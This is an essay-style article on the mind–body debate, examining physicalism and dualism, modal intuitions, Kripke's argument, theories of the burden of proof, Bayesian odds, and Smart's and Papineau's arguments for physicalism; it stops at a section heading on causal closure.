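# Burden of Proof and Intuition in the Debate over Whether the Mind Is Physical

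## What it means to say that the mind is, or cannot be, physical

The mind–body problem is the problem of how thoughts, feelings and sensations relate to the body, and in particular the brain. The two main answers today are physicalism and dualism. Physicalism, also called materialism, is the view that everything, including the mind, is either physical or necessitated by the physical. Dualism is the view that minds, or some properties of experience, are something over and above the physical. Contemporary defenders of both views mostly agree that minds depend closely on brains, but they disagree about whether experience and the brain could have existed separately. No experiment can produce a case that merely could have happened, so much of the argument depends on what seems possible or impossible to people who think about it. Each side also claims that the other has the burden of proof, the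 obligation to support one's claim.

### Physicalism and dualism

In a narrow sense of "physical", a kidney is not physical, because the word "kidney" does not appear in any theory of fundamental physics. Andrew Melnyk uses this example in *A Case for Physicalism about the Human Mind* (2007), written for Internet Infidels, to introduce a wider sense. To be a kidney is to be something that filters blood, and in fact huge systems of particles do the filtering by obeying physical laws. Melnyk's physicalist holds that minds are physical in this wider sense.

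One of the two main forms of physicalism says that mental states are identical with physical states. On this view, pain is a certain activity of nerve cells, and philosophers use "C-fibre stimulation" as a placeholder for whichever activity neuroscience eventually identifies. The identity may hold between kinds (pain in general is one kind of brain event) or only between particulars (each single pain is some physical event). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) describes a problem with each version. Identity between kinds seems too strong, because physically very different creatures, perhaps a human and an octopus, might both be in pain. Identity between particulars seems too weak, because a dualist can accept that every particular thing is physical and add that some have non-physical properties.

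The other form says that the physical facts necessitate the mental facts. David Lewis illustrates this with a picture made of dots on a grid. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but these features are nothing beyond the pattern of dots, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless they differ in at least one dot. Likewise, if physicalism is true of our world, then any possible world that duplicates ours physically duplicates it in every respect, minds included. Let S be a complete physical description of our world and S* a complete description of everything in it. Physicalism then implies that "if S, then S*" is a necessary truth. Identity implies this too, so nearly all physicalists accept it. Some philosophers think it is still not enough for physicalism, since one could hold that experiences are distinct from anything physical and yet follow from the physical by necessity.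 But this objection makes little difference to the arguments that rest on intuition, because they are arguments against the necessity itself.

Dualism also comes in two main forms. Substance dualism is the view that minds and bodies are distinct kinds of thing, where a substance is something that can exist by itself or, on another definition, a single thing that persists through time. René Descartes gave the version that most later discussion starts from. Property dualism is the view that a human being is one thing, with no separate soul, but has both physical properties and properties of experience, such as the way a tickle feels, that the physical properties neither constitute nor necessitate. This is a claim about the world, not just about vocabulary. A physicalist can accept that no phrase of physics could replace the word "pain", because the same is true of "hurricane", as the Stanford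 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dualism* (2003) observes.

Physicalism's lead is fairly recent. In 1949 Gilbert Ryle still called Descartes's view, which he opposed, the "official doctrine". Contemporary forms of physicalism became dominant only after papers by U. T. Place in 1956 and J. J. C. Smart in 1959. Property dualism revived towards the end of the century, and most of its current defenders are not motivated by theology. Gertler, in *Dualism*, defends a version that treats consciousness as part of nature, open to scientific study and subject to laws. But she denies that physical science, which explains things by the structure and behaviour of their parts, could explain consciousness completely.

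### Three kinds of possibility

Could a brain be in exactly the state it is in during a toothache while nothing hurts? This question can be read in at least three ways, and much confusion in the debate comes from shifting from one to another.

On one reading, to say that the mind cannot be physical is to say that what we know rules it out. Detectives use "cannot" in this sense when they say that Fred cannot be the killer because the evidence excludes him. This is epistemic possibility, and it varies with what a person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) describes a limiting case important to philosophers, that of a perfect reasoner who has made no observations. Whatever such a reasoner could establish is *a priori*, and authors sometimes use "conceivable" to mean whatever the reasoner could not rule out.

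The question may instead be about what the laws of nature allow, which philosophers call nomic possibility. In this sense, nothing can travel faster than light, regardless of what anyone knows.

Or the question may be about metaphysical possibility, which is what could have been the case in the broadest sense, regardless of the laws of nature or what we know. For example, you could have got up later today, and many philosophers think the laws themselves could have been different. A "possible world" is a complete way things could have been, and a necessary truth is one that holds in all possible worlds.

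A hypothesis can be epistemically possible but metaphysically impossible. Before anyone had done the chemistry, for example, nobody could rule out the hypothesis that gold has atomic number 78. Its atomic number is 79, and if having that number is part of what it is to be gold, then nothing with atomic number 78 is gold in any possible world, however yellow and heavy it may be.

A dualist of Gertler's sort and a physicalist can agree about the toothache on the nomic reading, since both can accept that, given the actual laws, the brain state always comes with pain. Suppose neuroscience found a kind of neural activity that occurs when, and only when, someone is in pain. The physicalist would say that the activity is the pain or necessitates it, while the dualist would say that a law of nature links two different things. Both hypotheses predict the same correlation, so the correlation alone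 cannot decide between them. Melnyk does count such findings as evidence for physicalism, because the physicalist can explain them without adding laws that connect minds to brains. But that is an argument about which explanation is better, which more brain scans would not settle.

The remaining dispute is about necessity. Physicalism may be contingent, true of our world but false of a possible world that contains ghosts, but it implies that, given the physical facts of our world, these experiences had to occur. The property dualist denies this, holding that the same physical facts could have held without the experiences. On the usual logic of metaphysical possibility, whatever is possible is necessarily possible, so the dualist's claim is also necessary if it is true. The claim that a physical thing *cannot* think or feel is a broader claim of necessity, because it covers every possible physical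 thing.

Philosophers disagree about how closely epistemic and metaphysical possibility are linked. David Chalmers and Frank Jackson hold that there is only one space of possible worlds, and that cases like gold arise because a sentence can describe those worlds in two different ways. But they disagree about the mind. Chalmers argues that the physical truths do not necessitate the mental ones, while Jackson, in his later work, argues that an ideal reasoner could deduce the mental truths from the physical. Other physicalists reject the link between the two kinds of possibility. They hold that the physical truths necessitate the mental ones, even though no amount of reasoning would be enough to deduce the mental truths from the physical.

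### Why a true identity is necessary

Until the 1970s, many physicalists thought that pain is identical with a brain process but might not have been. A short proof makes that position hard to hold. In *The Necessity of Identity*, Leech traces the proof to a 1947 paper by Ruth Barcan and finds the now familiar version in W. V. Quine in 1953 and later in Saul Kripke, who made it famous. The proof uses □ for "necessarily".

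1. If x is y, then whatever is true of x is true of y: $x = y \supset (Fx \supset Fy)$.
2. Everything is necessarily identical with itself: $\Box(x = x)$.
3. Let F be "is necessarily identical with x". Step 1 then gives $x = y \supset (\Box(x = x) \supset \Box(x = y))$.
4. Step 2 supplies the middle part, which leaves $x = y \supset \Box(x = y)$.

When x is water and y is H₂O, the proof starts from the premise that water is necessarily water. If water is H₂O, then whatever is true of water is true of H₂O, including that water is necessarily identical with it. So water is necessarily H₂O. Chemists had to discover this identity by experiment, but it could not have been otherwise. If some other clear, drinkable liquid filled a world's rivers, it would be a substitute for water. The proof works only if "is necessarily identical with x" can be true of a thing however one refers to it, and Quine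 stated the result with that condition.

Some true identity statements seem as though they could have been false. The first Postmaster General of the United States was the inventor of bifocals, but he might never have invented them. Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, replies that these two descriptions pick out different people in different possible worlds. The proof that identities are necessary concerns the man, Benjamin Franklin, who could not have failed to be himself. A term that picks out the same thing in every world is a "rigid designator", and Kripke argues that "water", "heat", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are all rigid designators. So if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could have existed without the other.

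This makes intuitions about possibility more important. A physicalist who thought the identity contingent could accept that C-fibres might have fired painlessly. Given the proof, however, a single metaphysically possible case of painless C-fibre stimulation is enough to show that pain is not C-fibre stimulation in the actual world. If judgements about what could have happened are evidence at all, they are evidence about what pain is. The physicalist must therefore deny that such a case is possible and, in Kripke's view, must also explain why it seems possible.

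For water and heat, Kripke can explain why the scientific identity seems as if it might have been false. He says that heat seems as if it might not have been the motion of molecules because we confuse this with a real possibility, that something else might have produced the *sensation* of heat in us. He thinks the same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels exactly like pain is pain. C-fibre stimulation without pain therefore still seems possible. Kripke did not present this as a refutation. He wrote that the failure of the usual analogies is "no proof that no moves are available", although he thought it counted heavily against the usual forms of materialism.

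### Arguments against physicalism, and how philosophers divide

Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, started from Kripke's argument but drew a different conclusion, about explanation, now known as the explanatory gap. Once we know how H₂O molecules attract one another at different temperatures, we can see why lukewarm water must take the shape of its glass. But from a complete account of the C-fibres, we might learn what causes them to fire and what their firing causes, and still wonder why it feels the way pain does, or like anything at all. In *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, Levine argues that the standard thought experiments fail to show that experience is non-physical, but do show that physicalist theories cannot explain its felt character, which he regards as a deep inadequacy in them.

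Three kinds of argument against physicalism rely on intuition in different ways. An argument from possibility describes a case in which the physical facts are the same but the experience is missing. If such a case is possible, the physical does not necessitate experience. Kripke's example of C-fibres firing without pain is one such case. The best-known is the zombie, an imagined physical duplicate of a person that has no conscious experience. One possible case is enough, so the argument depends entirely on the claim that the case is possible.

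An argument from impossibility concludes instead that we are not wholly physical, because no physical thing could think, feel, or be a unified subject, and we plainly do these things. The classic source is Leibniz's picture of a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, in which a visitor would find only parts pushing on other parts. Since the premise about physical things is universal, a single possible physical thinker would refute it.

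Arguments from a failure of explanation begin with something like Levine's explanatory gap or Jackson's knowledge argument, in which a scientist knows every physical fact about colour vision but has never seen red. They need a further inference, that what we cannot explain by or deduce from the physical facts is not physical. Levine declined to draw that inference, as do many physicalists who accept the gap.

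Of the 7,685 philosophers invited to take the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 1,785 completed it. On the mind, 51.9 per cent accepted or leaned towards physicalism, 32.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-physicalism, and 15.9 per cent gave some other answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on a separate question about consciousness, which offered more options, 22 per cent favoured dualism and 8 per cent panpsychism (the view that mentality is present in the basic constituents of matter). Asked whether there is a "hard problem" of explaining why physical processes should come with experience at all, 62.4 per cent said yes, so a fair number of physicalists must think so too.

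On zombies, 24.4 per cent of respondents said that they are metaphysically possible, 36.5 per cent, the largest group, that they are conceivable but not possible, and 16.4 per cent that they are not even conceivable; the rest gave other answers. With a response rate of 23 per cent, small differences in these numbers mean little. But clearly fewer respondents accept that zombies are possible than reject physicalism, so some opponents of physicalism must have other grounds for their view.

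## What a burden of proof is and when it shifts

### Courts, debates and presumptions

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove that the accused committed the crime. If it fails, the court acquits, even if nobody has offered evidence of innocence. According to Cargile's *On the Burden of Proof*, a judge originally determined the burden of proof. The court accepted some claims as true, and the judge could require either party to prove the others. The judge or jury then decided whether that party had succeeded.

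Under the Auckland Debating Association's guidelines for formal debates, an argument stands, however weak, until the other team rebuts it. An adjudicator who notices a factual error cannot penalise it unless the other team points it out.

The classic account of burdens outside such institutions is in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) by Richard Whately, an Anglican clergyman. Whately said that a view has a presumption in its favour when it stands until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. The burden of proof then lies on whoever disputes the view. He explicitly distinguished having this presumption from being probable. He thought existing institutions have the presumption simply because change is not good in itself, so anyone who wants a change should give a reason for it. He thought prevailing opinions and people accused of crimes have it too.

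Whately's presumptions can change sides. He thought the first Christians had the burden of proof because they preached something new, but that in his own day it lay on those who rejected Christianity. One presumption can also cancel another. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction is proposing a change, but can reply that every restriction is an evil in itself, so its defenders should show that it is necessary. The presumption can also favour different people at once. An Anglican and a Presbyterian may each stay in their own church until they hear a good reason to leave. This may be a sensible way to decide which church to attend, but it doesn't establish which church is right.

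Whately also warned that having the presumption can be a disadvantage. People who have always taken their religion for granted may never have looked for reasons to believe it, and when they first meet objections, they wrongly suppose that they must answer every one or give up their religion. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that there are objections to a plenum (a space completely full of matter) and objections to a vacuum, but one of them must be true. Physicalism and each of its rivals likewise face serious objections, yet physicalism is either true or false.

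### When the aim is truth

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, argue that courts and debates are bad models for the rest of our reasoning. They think one side can legitimately bear a heavier burden only when this serves the aim of the activity, and truth is not the main aim of a debate or a trial. A debate tests how well the teams argue, and a criminal trial protects people's rights, which is why courts sometimes refuse to consider good evidence. When New Zealand police found marijuana in Chris Fowlie's pocket during an unlawful search, the judge excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. A court can also presume someone innocent without believing that he is. It acts as if he were innocent because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

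Safety can justify an uneven burden for a similar reason. If a handyman who has come to clean your gutters asks whether your ladder is safe, the burden should be on you to show that it is, not on him to show that it isn't, because a fall is much worse than a dirty gutter.

Philosophers and scientists mostly aim at truth, and Dare and Kingsbury think that everyone in such inquiries normally has the same burden. They use the history of stomach ulcers to show what can go wrong otherwise. In the early 1980s, doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence linking ulcers to a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*. An Australian gastroenterology conference accepted 59 of the 67 papers submitted that year but rejected Marshall's, which reported a study in which every participant with a duodenal ulcer had the bacterium. A double-blind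 trial in 1988 clearly showed the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. Dare and Kingsbury think the mistake was to treat the acid theory as a default that only overwhelming evidence could displace.

They add that doctors had some reason to be slow to change their prescriptions, since the existing drugs were safe and, by one estimate, healed about 95 per cent of ulcers within several weeks, while the antibiotics had side effects. But this reason had no bearing on what caused ulcers.

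Dare and Kingsbury argue that an established theory has the same burden of proof as a new one. They say its supporters usually have less left to do, because they can point to evidence that earlier researchers have already gathered. On this view, a consensus is only a convenient summary of the evidence for a theory and is not itself evidence. That seems too strong, since people who cannot check the evidence can reasonably take the experts' agreement as a sign that it is good. But this objection doesn't affect their main point, because a theory that has met its burden was not exempt from it.

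Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions where an uneven burden helps people find the truth. The buyer of a used car has to find out what is wrong with it, because the seller knows more about the car but has a motive to hide its faults. In tax law, taxpayers have to prove what they earned because they have the records. Neither exception applies easily to the mind–body problem, because dualists and physicalists can read the same arguments and neither side has evidence that the other lacks.

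### Having evidence and giving it

The claim that burdens are usually even seems to conflict with how people talk. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, people don't normally ask you for evidence, but if someone denies it, you can reasonably ask why. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, explain this by distinguishing two kinds of burden. An attitudinal burden is the requirement to *have* enough evidence for what you believe, while a dialectical burden is the requirement to *give* evidence in a discussion. They compare this to a visa, which a foreign visitor always needs to have but only occasionally has to show.

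An attitudinal burden cannot shift from one person to another. The requirement to have good evidence for a belief still applies to you after you have met it. If truth is the only aim, attitudinal burdens are also even, meaning that a claim and its denial need equally good evidence. Their probabilities add up to 1, so whatever raises one lowers the other by the same amount, and it would make no sense to ask for better evidence on one side. Aijaz and colleagues therefore agree with Dare and Kingsbury about attitudinal burdens. They trace every uneven one to a difference in how bad the possible mistakes would be, as with the ladder. If a wrong turn at a fork in the road would make you equally late either way, you need as much evidence for going left as for going right.

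A dialectical burden can shift, and a person can discharge it by giving an adequate argument. It often falls more heavily on one side even when truth is the only aim, because people have limited time and would get nowhere if they had to defend everything they said. If a stranger says his name is Chris, anyone who doubts it should say why. But someone who says the Crimean War was faked should offer some support before other people spend time on the idea. And when one person already has the evidence, that person can usually share it more quickly than everyone else can find it, which is how Aijaz and colleagues explain the tax rule.

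These are rules of thumb for efficient discussion, and how they apply depends on what the discussion is for. The pianist Edward Steuermann once told a man that he played twelve-tone music from memory. The man had written an essay arguing that nobody could, and he called Steuermann a liar. Bystanders who want to know the truth can take Steuermann's word. But if the two men are trying to reach agreement, Steuermann should give his critic some evidence, perhaps a performance. More generally, Aijaz and colleagues think that when people openly disagree and want to reach a common view by argument, anyone who takes a position has to defend it on request. Dualists and physicalists who argue with each other are in this situation, so neither can refuse to give reasons on the grounds that their own view is obvious.

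### An exchange about pain

Suppose a dualist tells a physicalist, who has not yet claimed anything, that pain is not a brain process. The physicalist asks her why she thinks so. The dualist now has to give a reason, and she gives Kripke's, that C-fibres could have fired without pain.

The physicalist accepts that true identities are necessary, but asks how the dualist knows that C-fibres could have fired painlessly. She still has to support this premise, but only this one. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, borrow a distinction from Henry Prakken and his colleagues between global and local burdens. A person's global burden concerns what they ultimately want to establish, and stays fixed throughout the discussion. Local burdens concern particular steps, and can move back and forth. The dualist tries to discharge her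 local burden by saying that, on reflection, painless C-fibre firing seems possible. Philosophers disagree about whether this is any reason to believe the premise, but suppose that the physicalist gives it some weight.

He then says that the appearance is misleading, just as it was for people who thought that gold might have atomic number 78. This is a claim rather than a question, so he now has to support it. He has to explain why the two cases are alike, given Kripke's point that whatever feels exactly like pain is pain. If he also says that painless C-fibre firing is impossible, William Lycan would require an argument for that too, since Lycan places the burden of proof on anyone who calls something impossible when it is not obviously so.

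If the physicalist can explain the appearance away, the dualist needs some other support for her premise. If he cannot, her case becomes stronger. Either way, he has not yet given any reason to think that pain *is* a brain process. To establish that, he takes on a global burden of his own. He might start from the correlation between pains and brain states, but the dualist expects that correlation too, so he would need a reason for preferring his explanation of it to hers.

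None of these moves changes how much evidence the dualist or the physicalist needs for their belief. If the dualist runs out of answers first, this does not show that physicalism is true or that the physicalist has enough evidence for it. A listener who decides that the answer is unknowable needs evidence too, because this sort of committed neutrality is also a position, as Aijaz and colleagues note.

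### Rules for placing the burden

The simplest rule for deciding who has the burden of proof is that whoever asserts something has to support it. People seem to follow something like this rule. In experiments by Jeremy Bailenson, which Dare and Kingsbury cite, participants tended to give the burden to whoever had started the argument. But the rule is too demanding for ordinary remarks like "my name is Chris". And when both sides assert something, as dualists and physicalists usually do, it gives both a burden without determining whose is heavier.

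Some philosophers think that certain premises need no support until someone argues against them. Rhode (2017), in *The Burden of Proof in Philosophical Persuasion Dialogue*, calls this view dialogical foundationalism. The opposing view, dialogical egalitarianism, is that speakers must either support or withdraw any assertion that someone questions. The difference matters for arguments from intuition, because George Bealer has said that philosophers may keep using intuitions as evidence until someone gives them a reason to stop. Rhode rejects the existing arguments on both sides, several of them as circular. For example, foundationalists say it would be absurd to demand support for "1 − 1 = 0", which already assumes that egalitarianism is false.

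Rhode therefore asks what philosophers are trying to do when they argue. Rhode examined 110 articles published between 2006 and 2014, five from each of 22 highly ranked journals, and classified 105 as attempts to persuade an opponent, three as inquiries that test a hypothesis and two as deliberations about what to do. Rhode argues that if you want to persuade someone who questions your premise, you should defend it, because insisting that it needs no defence won't persuade them.

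The counts alone do not establish this rule, and the classification depends on one person's judgement, although Rhode rechecked a fifth of the articles without changing any result. More importantly, the rule concerns only what is likely to persuade. Rhode accepts that you do not have to give up a belief because you fail to convince a persistent critic. So even if the rule is right, it does not settle whether an intuition you cannot defend to others is good evidence for you.

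Another familiar rule puts the burden on whoever makes the positive claim. In one of Berkeley's dialogues, Philonous uses it against Hylas, who wants to go on believing in matter until he hears a good reason not to. Pigliucci and Boudry object that we can rephrase any positive claim as a negative one. "Everything is physical" is equivalent to "nothing is non-physical", so a dualist and a physicalist can each claim to be merely denying what the other affirms. The rule also gives the wrong result for some claims that are naturally phrased as positive. Historians who say that the Nazis used Zyklon B in concentration camps are making a positive claim, but given the evidence we now have, the burden is on anyone who denies it.

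If the burden of proof falls on whoever challenges the accepted view, as Whately thought, then physicalists had it in the 1940s and dualists had it a few decades later. If good arguments changed philosophers' minds, we should look at those arguments. If not, the burden shifted only because a different view became popular.

Some philosophers doubt that any rule can settle who has the burden of proof. In *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) considers rules based on the form of a claim, on degrees of belief and on consequences, and concludes that none of them helps. He considers this a serious problem because he thinks philosophers need such rules to resolve many of their classic disputes. Heck (2013), answering a reader's question, knows of no reasonable way to tell who ought to have the burden and is not sure what follows from having it. Cargile's account of the phrase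 suggests why these questions are easier in court, where a judge can assign the burden and say what happens to a party who fails to meet it, than in philosophy, which has no such judge. Keith Lehrer has suggested that philosophers leave arguments about the burden of proof to the courts.

### Burdens as odds

The remaining rule gives the burden to whoever makes an extraordinary claim. Carl Sagan put it as "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", and David Hume made a similar point about miracles. Pigliucci and Boudry think that this is right as far as it goes, but that we need some way to tell which claims are extraordinary and how much evidence they require. They interpret an extraordinary claim as one that is improbable given what we already know. Probability theory then gives an answer to the question of how much evidence is enough. If $H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival hypotheses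 and $E$ is some new evidence, Bayes's theorem implies that

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the new evidence. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying them gives the new odds.

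Suppose there are five bags of marbles. In four of them, the type A bags, 40 per cent of the marbles are red. In the other, the type B bag, 80 per cent are red. You choose a bag at random, so the prior odds are 4 to 1 that it is type A. You then draw one marble, and it is red. This is twice as probable if the bag is type B, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in favour of type B, and the new odds are

$$\frac{4}{1}\times\frac{0.4}{0.8}=\frac{2}{1}.$$

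The bag is still more likely to be type A, but the probability has fallen from 80 per cent to about 67 per cent. If you put the marble back, shake the bag and draw another red one, the odds become even, and a third red marble makes type B twice as likely as type A. So Sagan's maxim is right that an improbable hypothesis needs more evidence, but several ordinary pieces of evidence can be enough. A red marble has the same likelihood ratio whatever the prior odds are, so low prior odds don't justify ignoring it.

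Prior odds are different from a standard of proof, which is how probable a hypothesis has to be before you accept it or act on it. Odds of 2 to 1 that the bag is type A would meet the standard of "on the balance of probabilities", but not "beyond reasonable doubt". How high the standard should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. For example, a court that counted one wrongful conviction as exactly as bad as a hundred wrongful acquittals should convict only when the odds of guilt are more than 100 to 1, which is a probability of about 99 per cent. It should keep to that standard even if most defendants were guilty and the prior odds therefore favoured guilt. Pigliucci and Boudry call a burden of proof prudential if it depends on how bad the mistakes would be, and evidential if it depends only on probabilities.

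A philosopher who says that the other side has a heavier burden might mean that it has to meet a higher standard of proof. The arguments of Dare and Kingsbury and of Aijaz and colleagues give us good reason to disagree, as long as the aim is truth. She might instead mean that the prior odds favour her own view. She may be right, but this is a further claim that needs evidence. Some physicalists, for instance, say that the odds favour physicalism because it is simpler. Whately's presumption is neither a higher standard of proof nor a claim about prior odds, since he says that it is not a matter of probability. It therefore determines only who has to give reasons, not which view is more likely to be true.

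Pigliucci and Boudry suggest basing prior odds on agreement among the relevant experts, since otherwise anyone who believes in alien visitors could choose odds that suit the belief. This works less well when the experts disagree. The PhilPapers survey found philosophers divided on whether the mind is physical, so by that measure neither physicalism nor its denial is extraordinary in the way alien visits are.

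### When missing proof is evidence

People often treat the other side's failure to meet a burden of proof as proof of their own view. This is an argument from ignorance, and the main problem with it is that a claim can be true even if nobody has proved it. The same reasoning would also support contradictory conclusions, since one side could say "nobody has proved that the mind is physical, so it is not" and the other could say "nobody has proved that the mind is not physical, so it is." Walton's *Burden of Proof* examines how the argument from ignorance relates to the burden of proof, along with the fallacy of begging the question, in which someone assumes what they have to prove.

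Still, it is sometimes reasonable to accept a claim because nothing counts against it. Pigliucci and Boudry contrast Senator Joseph McCarthy, who accused American citizens of communist sympathies because nothing in the files disproved them, with a biologist who assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. The biologist is reasonable because we already know that other species use DNA. McCarthy had no comparable evidence about the people he accused, and a false accusation could do them great harm.

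Missing evidence can also count against a hypothesis if we would expect to find that evidence were the hypothesis true. Suppose a search would find something nine times out of ten if it were there, and never gives a false alarm. Then an unsuccessful search is ten times as probable if the thing is absent as if it is present, which is strong evidence of absence. But if the search would find it only one time in a hundred, failing to find it is almost no evidence of absence. This is why Pigliucci and Boudry think gaps in the fossil record are weak evidence against evolution. Fossils rarely form, so we should expect many gaps. But if alien spacecraft had been visiting for decades, we should expect better evidence than blurry photographs.

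They also describe how the burden moves in such cases. Suppose a hypothesis and its denial start with equal odds, and critics argue that if the hypothesis were true, we should have found a certain kind of evidence. Its defenders then have to produce that evidence or give an independent reason not to expect it. If they can do neither, the absence of that evidence counts against the hypothesis.

A dualist can argue that if physicalism were true, someone would by now have explained why the firing of C-fibres hurts. This argument has little force against physicalists who think the explanatory gap will always remain, because they never expected such an explanation. It has more force against those who, like Jackson in his later work, think an ideal reasoner could close the gap. They need to say why we have not closed it, and they may answer that we are far from ideal reasoners and still know too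 little about the brain.

A physicalist can argue that if C-fibres could have fired without pain, dualists should be able to prove it without appealing to how things seem. But it is not clear why we should expect such a proof. For example, you could have got up later today, and nobody has proved that without relying at some point on what seems possible.

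## Whether physicalism may be presumed until it is refuted

Many physicalists think dualists should have to argue first. They say that physicalism is simpler, that science has explained so much else in physical terms, and that minds affect bodies and depend on brains in ways dualists struggle to explain. If these are good reasons to believe physicalism, the physicalists' advantage comes from evidence. Otherwise, physicalism has at most the kind of presumption Whately described, which is no reason to think a view is true.

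### Smart's confession of faith

Smart (1959), in *Sensations and Brain Processes*, resisted dualism mainly because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not believe in more kinds of thing than we need. Scientists were increasingly able to treat living things as physical and chemical mechanisms, and Smart expected them to explain human behaviour the same way. If dualism were true, sensations would then be the only thing without a physical explanation, which he found "frankly unbelievable".

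Smart also objected specifically to the basic laws that would be needed to link particular brain processes to particular nonphysical sensations. He expected physicists to discover new basic laws, but only ones relating simple things, such as particles. A basic law about an arrangement of billions of neurons would be unlike any that we know. He called such sensations "nomological danglers", a term he borrowed from Herbert Feigl, because laws would attach them to the physical world but they would have no effect on it.

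Smart called this "largely a confession of faith" and added that if a philosophical argument seemed to force him to believe in danglers, he would suspect a catch in it. In *Giving Dualism its Due*, Lycan (2009), a materialist for forty years, shares Smart's disbelief but points out that refusing to believe something is not an argument. Smart's remark about laws does suggest an argument. If all the basic laws discovered so far concern simple things, that is some evidence that the undiscovered ones do too. But physicists discovered those laws by studying things other than experience, and dualists claim that experience is different.

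Smart gave a more careful argument at the end of his paper. Experiments can show that sensations have to do with the brain and not the heart or liver. But he thought no experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause sensations but sensations have no physical effects. He compared epiphenomenalism to a theory of the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse, who held that the earth began about 4000 BC with eroded cliffs and fossils already in place. Gosse's theory fits everything a geologist could find, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained, such as why pterodactyl bones have the shape they do. Smart thought the dualist's laws linking brain processes to sensations were just as hard to believe.

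However, Smart held that simplicity favours physicalism only if no good philosophical argument forces us to accept dualism and both views fit the facts equally well. So a physicalist cannot use his argument to justify ignoring the arguments for dualism. Smart himself spent most of the paper answering eight objections.

### When simplicity counts

Gertler suspects that the appeal of simplicity makes people feel that dualists have the heavier burden. She accepts that a successful physicalist theory might well have fewer basic kinds of thing and fewer basic laws. But simplicity normally helps us choose between theories only when they account for the data equally well, and dualists argue that physicalism does not account for what we learn by introspection. A physicalist who dismisses this data because it would complicate the theory is appealing to simplicity before showing that the theories account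 for the data equally well. Lycan agrees. He thinks that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, but that this matters only when nearly everything else is equal.

Gertler also doubts that simplicity is a sign of truth at all. As Michael Huemer has argued, it is circular to defend simplicity by saying that scientists prefer simple theories and that their theories turn out to be true, because our reason for thinking that successful theories are true is that this is the simplest explanation of their success. On the other side, Melnyk, in *Materialism*, points out that for almost any hypothesis we accept, we could invent a rival that predicts the same evidence, as Gosse did. Anyone who gives simplicity no weight needs some other reason to reject Gosse's theory. This seems a good reason to give simplicity some weight, but it does not tell us how much. Simplicity affects the prior odds,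 and strong enough evidence could outweigh it.

Physicalists sometimes complain that dualists rely on armchair reasoning. Gertler replies that physicalists need it too. If you see a cat on a mat, you know that cats can be on mats, but you cannot observe that something is necessary or impossible. Since physicalism is partly a claim about necessity, observation alone cannot establish it.

Both sides need armchair reasoning, but not of the same kind. A physicalist can argue that pain is a brain process because this best explains the correlation between them, and then use Barcan's proof to conclude that the identity is necessary. This requires logic and a preference for simple explanations. Unlike Kripke's argument about C-fibres, it does not require a judgement about whether some imagined case is possible. So someone who distrusts such judgements has more reason to doubt Kripke's argument than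 the physicalist's. Physicalists who think that brain processes necessitate pain without being identical to it need a longer argument.

### The causal argument

David Papineau's causal argument, which he published in this form in 2002, does not start from simplicity. In Gertler's version, it has three premises:

1. Some conscious experiences have physical effects.
2. Every physical effect has a purely physical history that is enough to cause it.
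3. The physical effects of experiences do not always have two separate causes, each sufficient on its own.

So the experiences in premise 1 are identical with some of the physical causes in premise 2. Suppose a tickle makes you laugh. By premise 2, the principle of causal closure (also called the completeness of physics), physical events in your body and surroundings were enough to make you laugh. If the tickle was not one of those events, your laughter had two sufficient causes, and by premise 3 this is not always so. A physicalist avoids the problem by saying the tickle was one of the physical events.

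The dualist can deny any of the premises. She can deny premise 1 by accepting epiphenomenalism and saying that a brain process causes both the tickle and the laughter. Gertler thinks this conflicts less with common sense than it first appears to. But it is awkward for a dualist who relies on introspection, because it implies that your pain plays no part in causing you to say you are in pain. Lycan notes that Papineau himself defends the premise on the ground that a view without causally idle conscious states is simpler. This again raises the question of when simplicity counts in a view's favour.

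A dualist can respond to premise 3 by saying that our actions regularly have two sufficient causes, one mental and one physical. If two alarm clocks go off together, each may be enough to wake you, and neither stops the other from working. Melnyk objects that this adds causes without explaining anything new, and that it requires an enormous series of coincidences. Nobody arranged for minds and neurons to keep producing the same movements, as somebody arranges for two bullets from a firing squad to hit the same man. The coincidence objection is weak against dualists who think that a law of nature links each experience to a brain state, since the law would ensure that both causes are present. The objection that the second cause explains nothing new is harder to answer. Lycan finds the idea of double causation "silly and stupid", but the only evidence he can find against it is that it is less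 simple.

A dualist can deny premise 2, causal closure. Lycan observes that quantum mechanics seems to allow physical events without sufficient physical causes, which leaves room for a mind to influence them. A physicalist can respond by weakening the premise to say that earlier physical events fix the *chances* of every physical event. A mind that influenced the body would then have to change those chances.

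David Lewis and D. M. Armstrong had earlier offered a shorter causal argument. Pain is whatever state plays a certain role, which includes being caused by tissue damage and making people wince. Neuroscientists discover that the firing of C-fibres plays this role. So pain is the firing of C-fibres. Lycan thinks that a dualist should reject the first premise, because pain is first of all what *feels* like pain, and we learn from experience what causes it. He adds that an arrangement of beer cans could be in a state that played the role and yet feel nothing. And a dualist who believes in double causation will say that two states play the role.

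### Whether closure is an article of faith

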